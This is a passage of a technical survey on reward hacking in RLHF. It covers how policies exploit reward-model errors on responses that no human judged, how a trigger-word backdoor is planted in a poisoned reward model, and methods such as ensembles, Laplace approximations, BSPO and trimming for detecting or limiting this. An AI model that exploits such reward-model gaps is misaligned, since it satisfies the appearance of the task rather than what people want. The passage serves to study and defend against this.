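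This would still miss gaps between kinds of responses that judges saw but never compared. Miao and colleagues argue that the differences within labelled pairs have a covariance of about 2Σ, assuming the two responses in a pair are independent. In the earlier example, judges compared short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. If accuracy and length are each coded as +1 or −1, both have a variance of 1 across responses, so the approximation gives a variance of 2 for the differences in each. The actual variances are 4 for accuracy and 0 for length. The labels therefore contain no evidence about length, even though no single response looks unusual.

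The usefulness of the distance also depends on the features. When Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis in a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Compression seems to help by removing irrelevant variation, but it could also remove information about something that never varied in the labelled data, such as whether a citation is real. Li and colleagues found this kind of loss, called feature collapse, in an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

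### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the spread of several models' rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, writes the uncertainty from K models as

u(x,y) = √(Σₖ (rₖ(x,y) − r̄(x,y))²/(K − 1)),

where rₖ is the reward from model k and r̄ is the average. The interval for the reward is then r̄ ± βu, with β chosen by the developer.

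This spread can be large even when the models predict the same preference. If one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 7 and 6, u is 3.5 for each response. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each pair's rewards centred on zero. A developer can also avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the gap r(x,y) − r(x,y′). In this example the gap is 1 in both models, so its spread is 0.

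The more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose five models all overrate a confident tone by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between them. The ensemble's uncertainty score is then 0.3, and adding more models of the same kind would only make the estimate of that spread more precise. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Miao and colleagues likewise report that policies trained against ensembles still produced some hacked responses.

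One way to reduce shared errors is to make the models differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though their members still shared some errors. Another way is to use wide priors. *RewardUQ* does something similar by penalising each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, instead of pulling them all towards zero. The members then keep their initial disagreement in any direction that the labels don't measure, as the unregularised ensemble did in the two-feature example. But in one of the *RewardUQ* ensembles, every member receives the same text features from a frozen language model, so no member can respond to a difference that those features omit.

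Some methods assume that disagreement indicates error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards where an ensemble or a group of simulated annotators disagrees. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This bound is useful only if errors are small wherever disagreement is small, which would not hold for the five models that share a 2-point error. Combining the two signals also penalises well-measured splits among judges along with unsupported cases. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in simulated control tasks, not with language reward models.

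### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation estimates a Bayesian model's uncertainty from a single trained model. It treats the weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with a smaller spread in directions where changing the weights would make the labels fit much worse. *RewardUQ* applies it to a linear reward θᵀz, where z is the vector of a response's features from a frozen language model:

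H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI and u(x,y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and w gives more weight to pairs whose responses the model scores about equally. The paper's experiments leave out w to save computation, which makes H the same, apart from scaling, as the regularised matrix that Zhu and colleagues use. This score can therefore respond to a direction that the comparisons never measured.

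However, u is computed for a single response, and the labels only carry information about differences between responses. Suppose one feature records that the prompt is in French. Both responses to a prompt share it, so it never contributes to a difference, and the labels never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. With λ = 1 and a feature value of 1, the feature adds a variance of 1 to every response to a French prompt. If nothing else is uncertain and β = 1, the interval for a score gap of 3 runs from 1 to 5, so the lower limit on the predicted preference is 73% instead of 95%, even though the feature cancels out of the comparison. Using the difference d = z − z′ in place of z in the formula removes this false warning.

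Li and colleagues found a different weakness when they fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of an image classifier. As they added training data, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a model with no uncertainty in its weights. One explanation is that real features are rarely constant, so even incidental variation counts as evidence about the weights. Suppose labelled pairs differ by only about 0.01 in some direction, with λ = 1 and w left out. The standard deviation of the weight in that direction falls from 1 to 0.38 after 60,000 pairs and to 0.03 after 10 million. The model has learned the weight if the reward is linear in the features, but otherwise those tiny differences may be no guide to a new kind of response that differs by 1, and the low uncertainty is misleading.

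### What RewardUQ tested

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: the Laplace approximation, an ensemble of small networks that share a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters (small sets of extra weights throughout the language model), and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its rewards change.

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They repeated the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

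A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main measure rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

score = CT/(A + α(1 − A)) − CF/((1 − A) + αA).

Here A is the accuracy, CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong, and α is 0.2. For example, if a model is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 50% and confidently wrong on 5%, its score is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46.

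The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when that model was already a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors below 0.1 for predicted preferences and below 0.01 for their upper and lower limits.

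These tests don't show whether any of the methods detects unsupported inputs. RewardBench differs from the training data, so some of its pairs probably lack support, but the researchers didn't separate those pairs from the rest. A method could score well by being uncertain about close pairs and confident about everything else.

Good average calibration can also hide the problem. Suppose a model's estimated lower limit on its chance of being right is 80% for a group of pairs. Nine-tenths of the pairs are supported, and the model gets 90% of those right, but it gets only half of the unsupported pairs right. Overall it is right 86% of the time, which is above the limit, so the measured error in the limit is zero even though the limit is 30 points too high for the unsupported pairs.

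The 26 million earlier preference pairs also complicate the results because they shaped the features of the better starting models, but H counts only the pairs used to fit the final layer. The uncertainty for these models can therefore be high even where the earlier labels provided plenty of evidence. Their features may also already have lost distinctions that weren't needed to fit those labels.

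### Features that mark unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a detector for pairs in which a change that preserves the meaning reverses the reward model's preference. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text:

z = ReLU(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The method averages z over the words of each response, takes the size of the difference between the two responses on every feature, and passes these differences to a small classifier. The classifier outputs the probability that an alteration has reversed the preference.

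To train the detector, the researchers took pairs of responses that the reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking reversed. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affected the reward in some pairs, and in others they added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a deliberately poisoned reward model whose preferences reverse when the prompt contains a trigger word. The table shows the detector's accuracy on a harmlessness dataset.

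| Reward model and alteration | Raw hidden state | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Skywork 8B, added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The sparse features make these alterations easier to detect, but false alarms would be common if reversals were rare. If 5% of 10,000 pairs were paraphrases that reversed a preference, and the 5.4% error rate applied equally to altered and unaltered pairs, the detector would catch 473 of the 500 reversals and wrongly flag 513 of the other 9,500 pairs.

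Since the rewording keeps the meaning, human judgments of the original pair are also evidence about the reworded one. A reversal of this kind therefore shows that the reward model failed to apply those judgments, not that support was missing. Conversely, a reward model might consistently prefer answers with invented citations, however they are worded. The detector would then not flag those answers, even if no judge had ever seen an invented citation.

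### Why detectors need a sample of the target

Li and colleagues argue that users of OOD detectors want to know whether an input came from a different population, but most detectors measure something else. Distance-based detectors measure how unusual a model's features are, and uncertainty-based ones measure how uncertain its label prediction is. For a reward model, even knowing that an input came from a different population isn't enough. A faithful translation comes from a different population, but the human judgments the model was trained on may still support its score.

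Detectors built without knowledge of the unfamiliar cases also have a general limit. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar population, the detector does no better than random guessing on some unfamiliar population. A score's good result on translated text therefore does not guarantee that it will detect invented citations.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how much a detector improves when it is trained on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both populations, and its mean is 0 in the familiar population and 2 in the unfamiliar one. A detector trained only on familiar cases flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A detector trained on both populations flags only high values, which raises the AUROC to about 92%.

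The same was true of real image features. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it consistently outperformed the best of six standard detectors. They also found that limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required unfamiliar examples, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on other sets.

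The overlap classifier from the previous section has this advantage because it trains on both labelled and target cases, but it still depends on the features. Even with the largest image model, the classifier trained on both populations fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest dataset.

An overlap classifier also needs an up-to-date target sample. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It later recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice. An overlap classifier can fail in the same way when the policy changes, so the developer has to retrain it on a new target sample.

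## Trimming by withholding scores or keeping the policy within the labelled region

When a check flags a kind of case, the simplest response is to stop relying on the reward model for such cases. In causal inference, the equivalent is trimming, which means dropping cases without adequate overlap. A developer can trim an evaluation by leaving flagged cases out of the average. During training, the developer can withhold the scores of flagged responses or discourage the policy from producing them.

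### Why dropping cases can make an estimate more precise

A smaller sample usually gives a less precise estimate. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, work out when the opposite is true. In the hospital example, 100 of 200 patients in their fifties took the drug, but only two of 100 patients over 85 did. Suppose outcomes vary equally in every group, with variance σ². The estimated effect then has a variance of σ²(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.02σ² for the younger patients and σ²(1/2 + 1/98) = 0.51σ² for the older ones. For the average effect across all 300 patients, the variance is

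(2/3)² × 0.02σ² + (1/3)² × 0.51σ² ≈ 0.066σ².

Dropping the older patients therefore cuts the variance by about 70%, even though it removes a third of the sample.

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, a longer working version of the article, derive the general rule. If the analyst keeps a share q of the cases, the variance is proportional to

(1/q) × the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) over the cases kept,

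where e is the propensity score. Dropping cases lowers q, which raises the variance, but it can also remove very large terms from the average. The best set contains every case with a score between α and 1 − α, where α is the point at which a case's term is twice the average of the terms kept. In the hospital, the term is 4 for the younger patients and 51 for the older ones, so the older ones go. The rule never uses the outcomes, so the analyst can't choose the cases to get a preferred result.

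The best α depends on how the scores are distributed. Crump and colleagues tried various distributions and found that keeping scores from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a variance at most 4% above the minimum, while 0.01 to 0.99 could do considerably worse. They therefore recommend 0.1 to 0.9 as a rule of thumb. Trimming can discard most of the data. In a much-studied job-training dataset, their optimal rule kept only 312 of 2,675 people.

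For a reward model, setting the cutoff on the density ratio is safer than setting it on the propensity score, because the ratio doesn't depend on the sample sizes. With samples of equal size, a propensity score of 0.1 corresponds to a density ratio of 9, while the agent transcripts in the three-group example have a ratio of 100.

### A precise answer about a different population

Dropping the agent transcripts raises the effective sample size from about 4,570 to about 42,900. If the developer is estimating how often judges agree with the reward model, the largest possible margin of error falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. But 10% of the traffic no longer has a verdict, and the estimate now applies only to the other 90%.

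Suppose judges agree with the model on 80% of everyday advice, 70% of legal documents and 50% of agent transcripts, and on 75% of all traffic. After trimming, the developer would report about 78%, plus or minus half a point. That figure is correct for the remaining cases, but as an estimate for all traffic it is about three points too high, which is six times the stated margin.

Precision alone is also a poor guide to how much to drop. If the developer dropped the legal documents too, the effective sample size would rise again, to 44,950, because the remaining responses would all have equal weight. But the estimate would then exclude 30% of the traffic, including 10,000 legal documents in the target, even though 5,000 legal documents have labels.

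Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that trimming in general can leave a sample that may not represent the population policymakers care about, which makes the results less useful to them. Crump and colleagues advise analysts to report the imprecise estimate for everyone alongside the precise one for the trimmed sample.

Capping the weights, also called truncation, is the usual alternative. It keeps the original target population and accepts some bias, whereas trimming changes the population being studied, as Liu and colleagues explain in their tutorial on propensity score weighting. Xu, Gruber and van der Laan (2026), in *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, found that too little truncation inflates the variance, and they warn that too much can add bias by distorting the population the estimate describes. A lower limit of 5/(√n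 ln n) on the propensity score, where n is the sample size, worked well in their simulations. This is 0.023 for 1,000 cases and 0.0014 for 100,000. With the 100,000 responses in the example, it would leave the agent transcripts' weight at 100 and keep the original population, while the 0.1 rule would drop them to gain precision.

### Overlap weights

A cutoff of 0.1 treats scores of 0.099 and 0.101 completely differently, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) compared annual health spending by white and Hispanic Americans after adjusting for health and demographics. The estimated difference was $512 with everyone included, $446 after discarding people with propensity scores outside 0.01 to 0.99, and $1,247 after discarding those outside 0.05 to 0.95.

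Li and colleagues propose overlap weights, which reduce a case's influence gradually as its score approaches 0 or 1. Each case is weighted by its probability of belonging to the opposite group, so a treated patient with score e gets a weight of 1 − e and an untreated one gets e. They prove that, if outcomes are equally variable everywhere, these weights give the lowest variance of any weighting scheme that balances the two groups. In their comparison of white and Asian Americans, ordinary inverse-probability weights gave one woman almost a third of the total weight of the 1,522 Asian respondents. With overlap weights, the largest share was 0.08%.

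In medicine, this weighting emphasises patients whom doctors might reasonably treat either way, and Li and colleagues argue that studies should often focus on them. There is no similar reason to give the most weight to responses that are equally common in the labelled and target populations. In the three-group example, overlap weights would give an effective sample size of about 48,900, but agent transcripts would count for only 0.2% of the result even though they make up 10% of the traffic. A cutoff at least gives the developer a list of what it excluded.

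### Three responses to missing support

After leaving a case out of an average, we still have to decide what a policy should do when it could write such a response. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies this problem in systems such as film recommenders. The system receives a context x, such as a user's profile, takes an action y, such as recommending a film, and records a reward. A logging policy π₀ chose the actions in the records, and the task is to learn a better policy π from those records alone. In preference learning, the logging policy corresponds to whatever process chose the responses for judges to compare.

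An action is unsupported in a context if π₀ never takes it there. Sachdeva and colleagues define the support divergence of a policy as the probability that it takes an unsupported action:

D(π | π₀) = the average over contexts x of Σ π(y|x), summed over actions y with π₀(y|x) = 0.

If the 50 labelled agent transcripts didn't exist, the policy in the three-group example would have a support divergence of 0.1.

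The usual way to learn from such records is to weight each recorded reward by π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). Unsupported actions never appear in the records, so this method in effect assumes that their reward is 0. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, so 0 is the best possible reward. A good policy has a true average reward of −0.1, and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that each have a reward of −1, the estimate omits their contribution of −0.6, and both policies are estimated at −0.1.

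Their theorem covers the worst case. For any set of policies that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which this method, even with unlimited data, can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) × the largest support divergence in the set.

A single policy with high support divergence is enough to create this risk. In the proof, every supported action earns the minimum reward and every unsupported action earns the maximum, so the loss comes from never discovering the good actions.

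They compare three responses:

- Action restriction sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest.
- Reward extrapolation fills in a reward for unsupported actions, either the lowest possible value or a regression model's prediction.
- Policy restriction considers only policies whose support divergence is at most some limit κ, such as 0.05.

Using a reward model without any safeguard is reward extrapolation, since the model predicts a score for every response. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias of this approach equals the average prediction error on unsupported actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. If a reward model overrates agent transcripts by 2 points and these transcripts make up 10% of the policy's output, it overrates the policy by 0.2 points. The bias grows as training makes the overrated responses more common.

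Policy restriction requires knowing how often a policy leaves the supported region. The developer can estimate this frequency, the support divergence D, from the recorded probabilities, because the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the records has an expected value of exactly 1 − D. This is why the average weight fell to 0.9 in the overlap check when the labelled agent transcripts were deleted. The developer can then constrain D during training.

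Sachdeva and colleagues tested the methods on an image-classification dataset, where the action is the label the policy chooses, and on credit-card data. They removed support by setting every logging probability below 0.01 to zero, and varied how many actions this affected. Action restriction did poorly, which they attribute to it often removing the best action. Filling in the lowest possible reward generally did worse than using a regression model. Policy restriction performed well on both datasets, as did a doubly robust method that combines weighting with regression. When they hid input features from the regression model, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate, while policy restriction was unaffected.

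They prefer policy restriction for this reason, and also because κ explicitly limits the risk and the method needs little computation. Action restriction, by contrast, has to evaluate the old logging policies each time the new policy acts.

Policy restriction is harder to apply to texts. The estimate's error bound depends on the smallest non-zero logging probability. If that probability is 0.01, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million records. The bound is conservative, but a particular 200-word response can have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so the bound is useless for exact texts. A developer would have to apply the constraint to kinds of response or to much smaller units.

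### A support test for every token

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the smallest unit available, the token, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), treats a response as a series of actions, each adding one token to the text so far. The behaviour policy β(a|s) is the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if β(a|s) > 0, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

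To estimate β, Dai and colleagues keep the layer that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove when they turn a language model into a reward model. They then train one network both to score responses and to predict the tokens in the preference data. The extra task had almost no effect on the accuracy of the scores.

To test whether the flag identifies unreliable scores, they used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained smaller reward models on 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and paired each of the policy's responses with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The table shows how often the reward model and the gold model ranked the same response higher.

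| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Agreement on supported responses was about the same as on ordinary test data. On unsupported responses it was 9 to 18 points lower, though still better than guessing. Missing support may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported responses were more common later in training, when the policy had spent longer learning to exploit the reward model. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects.

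BSPO uses the flag to change how the policy learns. In reinforcement learning, the value Q(s,a) of a token is the total reward the policy can expect after choosing it. The standard update sets this to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next token, discounted by a factor γ. BSPO keeps that update for supported tokens but gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × E[Q(s′,a′)] if β(a|s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise.

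Suppose three tokens could come next. Two are supported and have values of 2 and 3. The third is unsupported and has a value of 8 because the reward model overrates where it leads. BSPO replaces the 8 with, say, −15, so the policy learns to choose the token worth 3. The penalty also affects earlier tokens at first. If the policy still picks the unsupported token half the time and the token worth 3 otherwise, the text leading up to that choice has a value of −6. Once the policy always picks the token worth 3, the value rises to 3, which is also what the standard update would give for that policy.

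Dai and colleagues prove that, in general, the penalty leaves the values of all supported tokens unchanged for a policy that uses only those tokens. They also prove that repeated updates improve the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. This is an advantage over penalties that also lower the scores of familiar responses. However, "best" means best according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't protect against errors on supported text.

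### Approximating zero

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so BSPO counts a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is at most 0.0001. Thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked, but the policy improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that the higher threshold penalises some familiar tokens and the lower one misses some unfamiliar ones.

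The threshold replaces a yes-or-no condition with a judgment about how rare is too rare, and for whole responses that judgment depends on length. Suppose ordinary labelled text contains a token below the threshold once in every 2,000 tokens. A 100-token response would then be flagged 5% of the time and a 400-token response 18% of the time, even though the labelled data covers both equally well.

A response can also be unsupported as a whole even if every token passes the test. In an invented citation, for example, a common surname, a plausible year and a familiar journal title may each be likely given the text before them. The test also doesn't account for which responses judges compared, so it would not detect the gap in the earlier example, where no judge compared a short answer with a long one.

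Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts are also a problem. The reward model may be unable to score any response to such a prompt reliably. The test might not detect this, because β is a language model's prediction and can give high probabilities to fluent text after a prompt unlike any in the preference data.

### How the BSPO policies performed

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained policies against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared BSPO with ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, a limit on the reward, and two ways of combining four reward models. The reward model's scores rose under every method, but the gold score fell under most. Under BSPO, both scores kept rising at all three sizes, and the gold score ended higher than under any other method. The average number of unsupported tokens per response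 stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply under methods that over-optimised.

The gold model is more consistent than people, so another test used GPT-4o as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Training steps | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Lowest score from an ensemble | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
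| 79 | 50.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| 158 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |

By step 158, ordinary training had made the policy worse than its starting point, while BSPO was still improving it. BSPO also did best with 15% label noise added to the reward model's training data, although every method did worse than without the noise. These results show that the token test is useful for preventing over-optimisation. They are weaker evidence that it finds the boundary of human judgment, since no people judged the policies' responses.

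### Distance from the starting model

A KL penalty also discourages the policy from writing unusual text, but it measures distance from the starting model, which can be very different from distance from the labelled data. If the starting model writes agent transcripts for a tenth of its traffic, the policy can keep doing so without penalty, even if no judge has seen one. Conversely, suppose judges compared thousands of answers laid out as tables, all written by other models, and the starting model uses a table once in 1,000 answers. A policy that uses tables in half its answers has a KL divergence of about 2.8 from the starting model, so it is penalised for moving towards text that judges know well.

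Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold score under BSPO kept rising at KL distances well beyond those at which the KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise. The two methods can be used together, and the published BSPO algorithm includes a KL term.

There is one setting in which a KL penalty does limit how far the policy can leave the labelled data. If ν is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence is

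π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/ν)/Z(x),

where π₀ is now the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the scores for a prompt span at most R points, no response can become more than e^(R/ν) times as likely as it was. For R = 4 and ν = 1, that is a factor of 55. If the starting policy also wrote the labelled responses, no density ratio for that prompt can exceed 55. With ν = 0.1 the factor is about 10¹⁷, which is no limit in practice. And if the labelled responses came from other models, even a strong penalty gives no such guarantee.

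### How much the labels need to cover

Researchers in preference optimisation describe these conditions in terms of coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the responses a policy would write. Coverage matters even when the policy never writes new responses during training, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons alone. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two labelled responses have changed relative to each other. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%. Halving both leaves the loss unchanged but moves 1.5 percentage points of probability to responses outside the pair, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

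One remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. Let V(π) be a policy's true gain over some reference policy, and L(π) its lowest gain under any such function. If the true reward is one of those functions, L(π) is never above V(π). A developer who picks the policy π̂ with the highest L then has, for any rival policy π*,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) = V(π*) − (V(π*) − L(π*)).

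So π̂ can fall short of the rival by at most the uncertainty that the labels leave about the rival's own gain. To do as well as a particular policy, the developer needs labels that cover only the responses that policy writes, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every possible response.

Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), a 2024 method, uses a softer form of pessimism. As Dai and colleagues describe it, an adversary picks a reward model that makes the policy look bad while still fitting the labels reasonably well. This adds a term to the DPO loss that keeps the probability of a baseline policy's responses from falling, which counteracts the drift towards text that no one has judged. In their experiments, RPO beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons and DPO did so in 66%. Against BSPO, RPO won 30% and DPO 26%. Dai and colleagues attribute BSPO's advantage to trying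 new responses during training, whereas DPO and RPO learn only from the recorded ones.

A pessimistic developer can miss the best policy when the labels cover it poorly. Suppose one policy writes only everyday advice and gains between 0.9 and 1.1 points under the reward functions that fit the labels. Another writes agent transcripts and gains between −1 and 3. The pessimistic developer picks the first. If the second's true gain is 2.5 points, the developer gives up at least 1.4.

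### Good behaviour that nobody has judged

All forms of trimming can rule out a new behaviour that people would have preferred. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that action restriction forbids the best action if it is unsupported, even when the data contain many similar actions in similar contexts. Action restriction performed poorly in their experiments, which suggests that this is a problem in practice. It is especially serious for language models, since developers often use reinforcement learning to get responses better than those in the labelled data.

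The main reply is that a developer can send flagged responses to human judges instead of banning them. The reward model can then be retrained on the judgments, as Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization does with responses that its energy-based score picks out. If a training run produces a million responses and 10% are flagged, a random sample of 400 flagged responses is enough to estimate how often judges agree with the reward model on them, to within 5 percentage points. In the three-group example, labelling another 950 agent transcripts would reduce their density ratio from 100 to about 5, below the cutoff of 9, so the developer could stop trimming them.

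The case for labelling more of the flagged responses is convincing when they form a recognisable kind and judges can tell good ones from bad. It fails for something like a flawed proof that most judges prefer, because more labels would only make the wrong answer look better supported. Labelling may also take days, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response within seconds. In the meantime, the policy can move on to another kind of response.

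The developer therefore has to decide what reward a flagged response gets in the meantime. BSPO assigns a very low value, which teaches the policy to avoid such responses. This is sensible if most of them exploit the reward model. A more neutral choice is the average score of the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Most reinforcement-learning methods change a response's probability according to how far its reward is above or below such an average, so this reward would not directly make flagged responses more or less likely. The policy would then keep producing examples for the judges to label, whereas under BSPO they would become too rare to collect.

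## Bounding the reward where no one has judged

Trimming answers a narrower question than the developer asked, while trusting the reward model answers the original question with a figure that the labels don't support. Partial identification keeps the original question and reports the full range of answers consistent with the labels and a stated assumption. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of work on this problem across the sciences, describes such a range as the correct form of answer when support is missing, not a sign that the method is too weak.

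*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term feasible set for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. In the earlier example with politeness and correctness, this set contains every pair of weights that add up to 2. A bound gives the lowest and highest values that a quantity takes across the set. Assumptions can make the set smaller, but they may be wrong, so Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, advises researchers to find out what they can conclude from the data alone before adding assumptions.

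### Using only the limits of the outcome

The weakest useful assumption is that the outcome has a minimum and a maximum. In the hospital example, let the outcome be 1 if a patient avoids a stroke and 0 otherwise, and suppose 40% of patients took the drug. Without further assumptions, we don't know how the other 60% would have done with it, so the average outcome with the drug could lie anywhere in a range 0.6 wide. We also don't know how the 40% would have done without it, so the average outcome without the drug has a range 0.4 wide. The drug's effect is the difference between the two averages, so the widths add and its range is 1 wide.

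These bounds come from *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989). They require neither unconfoundedness nor overlap, but they always include zero, so they cannot show whether a drug helps or harms.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, get a narrower range by assuming unconfoundedness but not overlap. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and e the propensity score, and suppose a share u of patients never take the drug, so that e = 0 for them. The derivation has three steps:

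1. Split the average into two parts: E[Y(1)] = (1 − u) × E[Y(1) | e > 0] + u × E[Y(1) | e = 0].
2. The records determine the first part, because unconfoundedness lets patients who took the drug represent similar patients who didn't.
3. The last average lies between 0 and 1, so E[Y(1)] has a range of width u.

If a share v of patients always take the drug, the average outcome without it has a range of width v by the same argument. The range for the effect then has width u + v, the share of patients without overlap.

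Suppose the 5% of patients with kidney failure never take a drug, and the drug raises the share avoiding a stroke by 10 percentage points among everyone else. Without the drug, 80% of the kidney patients avoid a stroke. With it, anywhere from 0% to 100% of them might, so the effect on them is between −80 and +20 points. The average effect across all patients is therefore between 5.5 and 10.5 points, which means the drug helps on average whatever it would do to the kidney patients.

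An analyst can also assume the worst about patients whose scores are merely close to 0 or 1. This widens the range but removes the very large weights that make ordinary estimates unstable. Susmann and colleagues try many cutoffs and report the narrowest interval, with a larger margin of error to account for picking it from many. With 162 combinations of settings, the multiplier for the margin of error rose from the usual 1.96 to about 2.1.

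The method was tested on simulated data in which a tenth of patients were almost certain to receive the treatment or almost certain not to. The true effect was 0.227. The table compares the bounds with a standard doubly robust estimate. An effect counts as detected if the 95% interval excluded zero.

| Simulated datasets | Cases | Average width, bounds | Average width, standard | Detection, bounds | Detection, standard |
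|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 34% | 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 100% | 57% |
| Only those with a weight above 100 | 100 | 0.46 | 1.90 | 49% | 3% |
| Only those with a weight above 100 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.35 | 100% | 31% |

The standard intervals became wider on average as the sample grew, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a patient with an enormous weight. In small samples without such a patient, the standard method was better.

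Susmann and colleagues also reanalysed six real datasets. In three of them, the standard interval covered every possible effect, from −1 to 1, while the bounds were 0.02 to 0.08 wide. One was a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart. The bounds imply that the catheter lowered 30-day survival by 3 to 10 percentage points. This conclusion depends on unconfoundedness, so it could be wrong if the sickest patients got catheters for reasons missing from the 72 recorded features. In two other datasets, which had good overlap, the methods gave similar widths. In the sixth, a study of whether legislators answered emails, the bounds were wider than the standard interval (0.74 against 0.64) because a relatively large share of cases lacked overlap.

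### Bounds on a win rate

This method works for win rates, which always lie between 0 and 1, but not for average rewards. A reward has no natural limits, so even one unsupported case could make the average arbitrarily high or low.

Suppose a new policy wins a share w of supported comparisons with the old policy, and a share u of the traffic is unsupported. The new policy's overall win rate is then between (1 − u)w and (1 − u)w + u. The table shows these bounds for a policy that wins 60% of supported comparisons.

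| Unsupported share of traffic | Overall win rate | Win rate needed on unsupported traffic to reach 50% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% to 64% | 0% |
| 20% | 48% to 68% | 10% |
| 30% | 42% to 72% | 27% |
| 40% | 36% to 76% | 35% |

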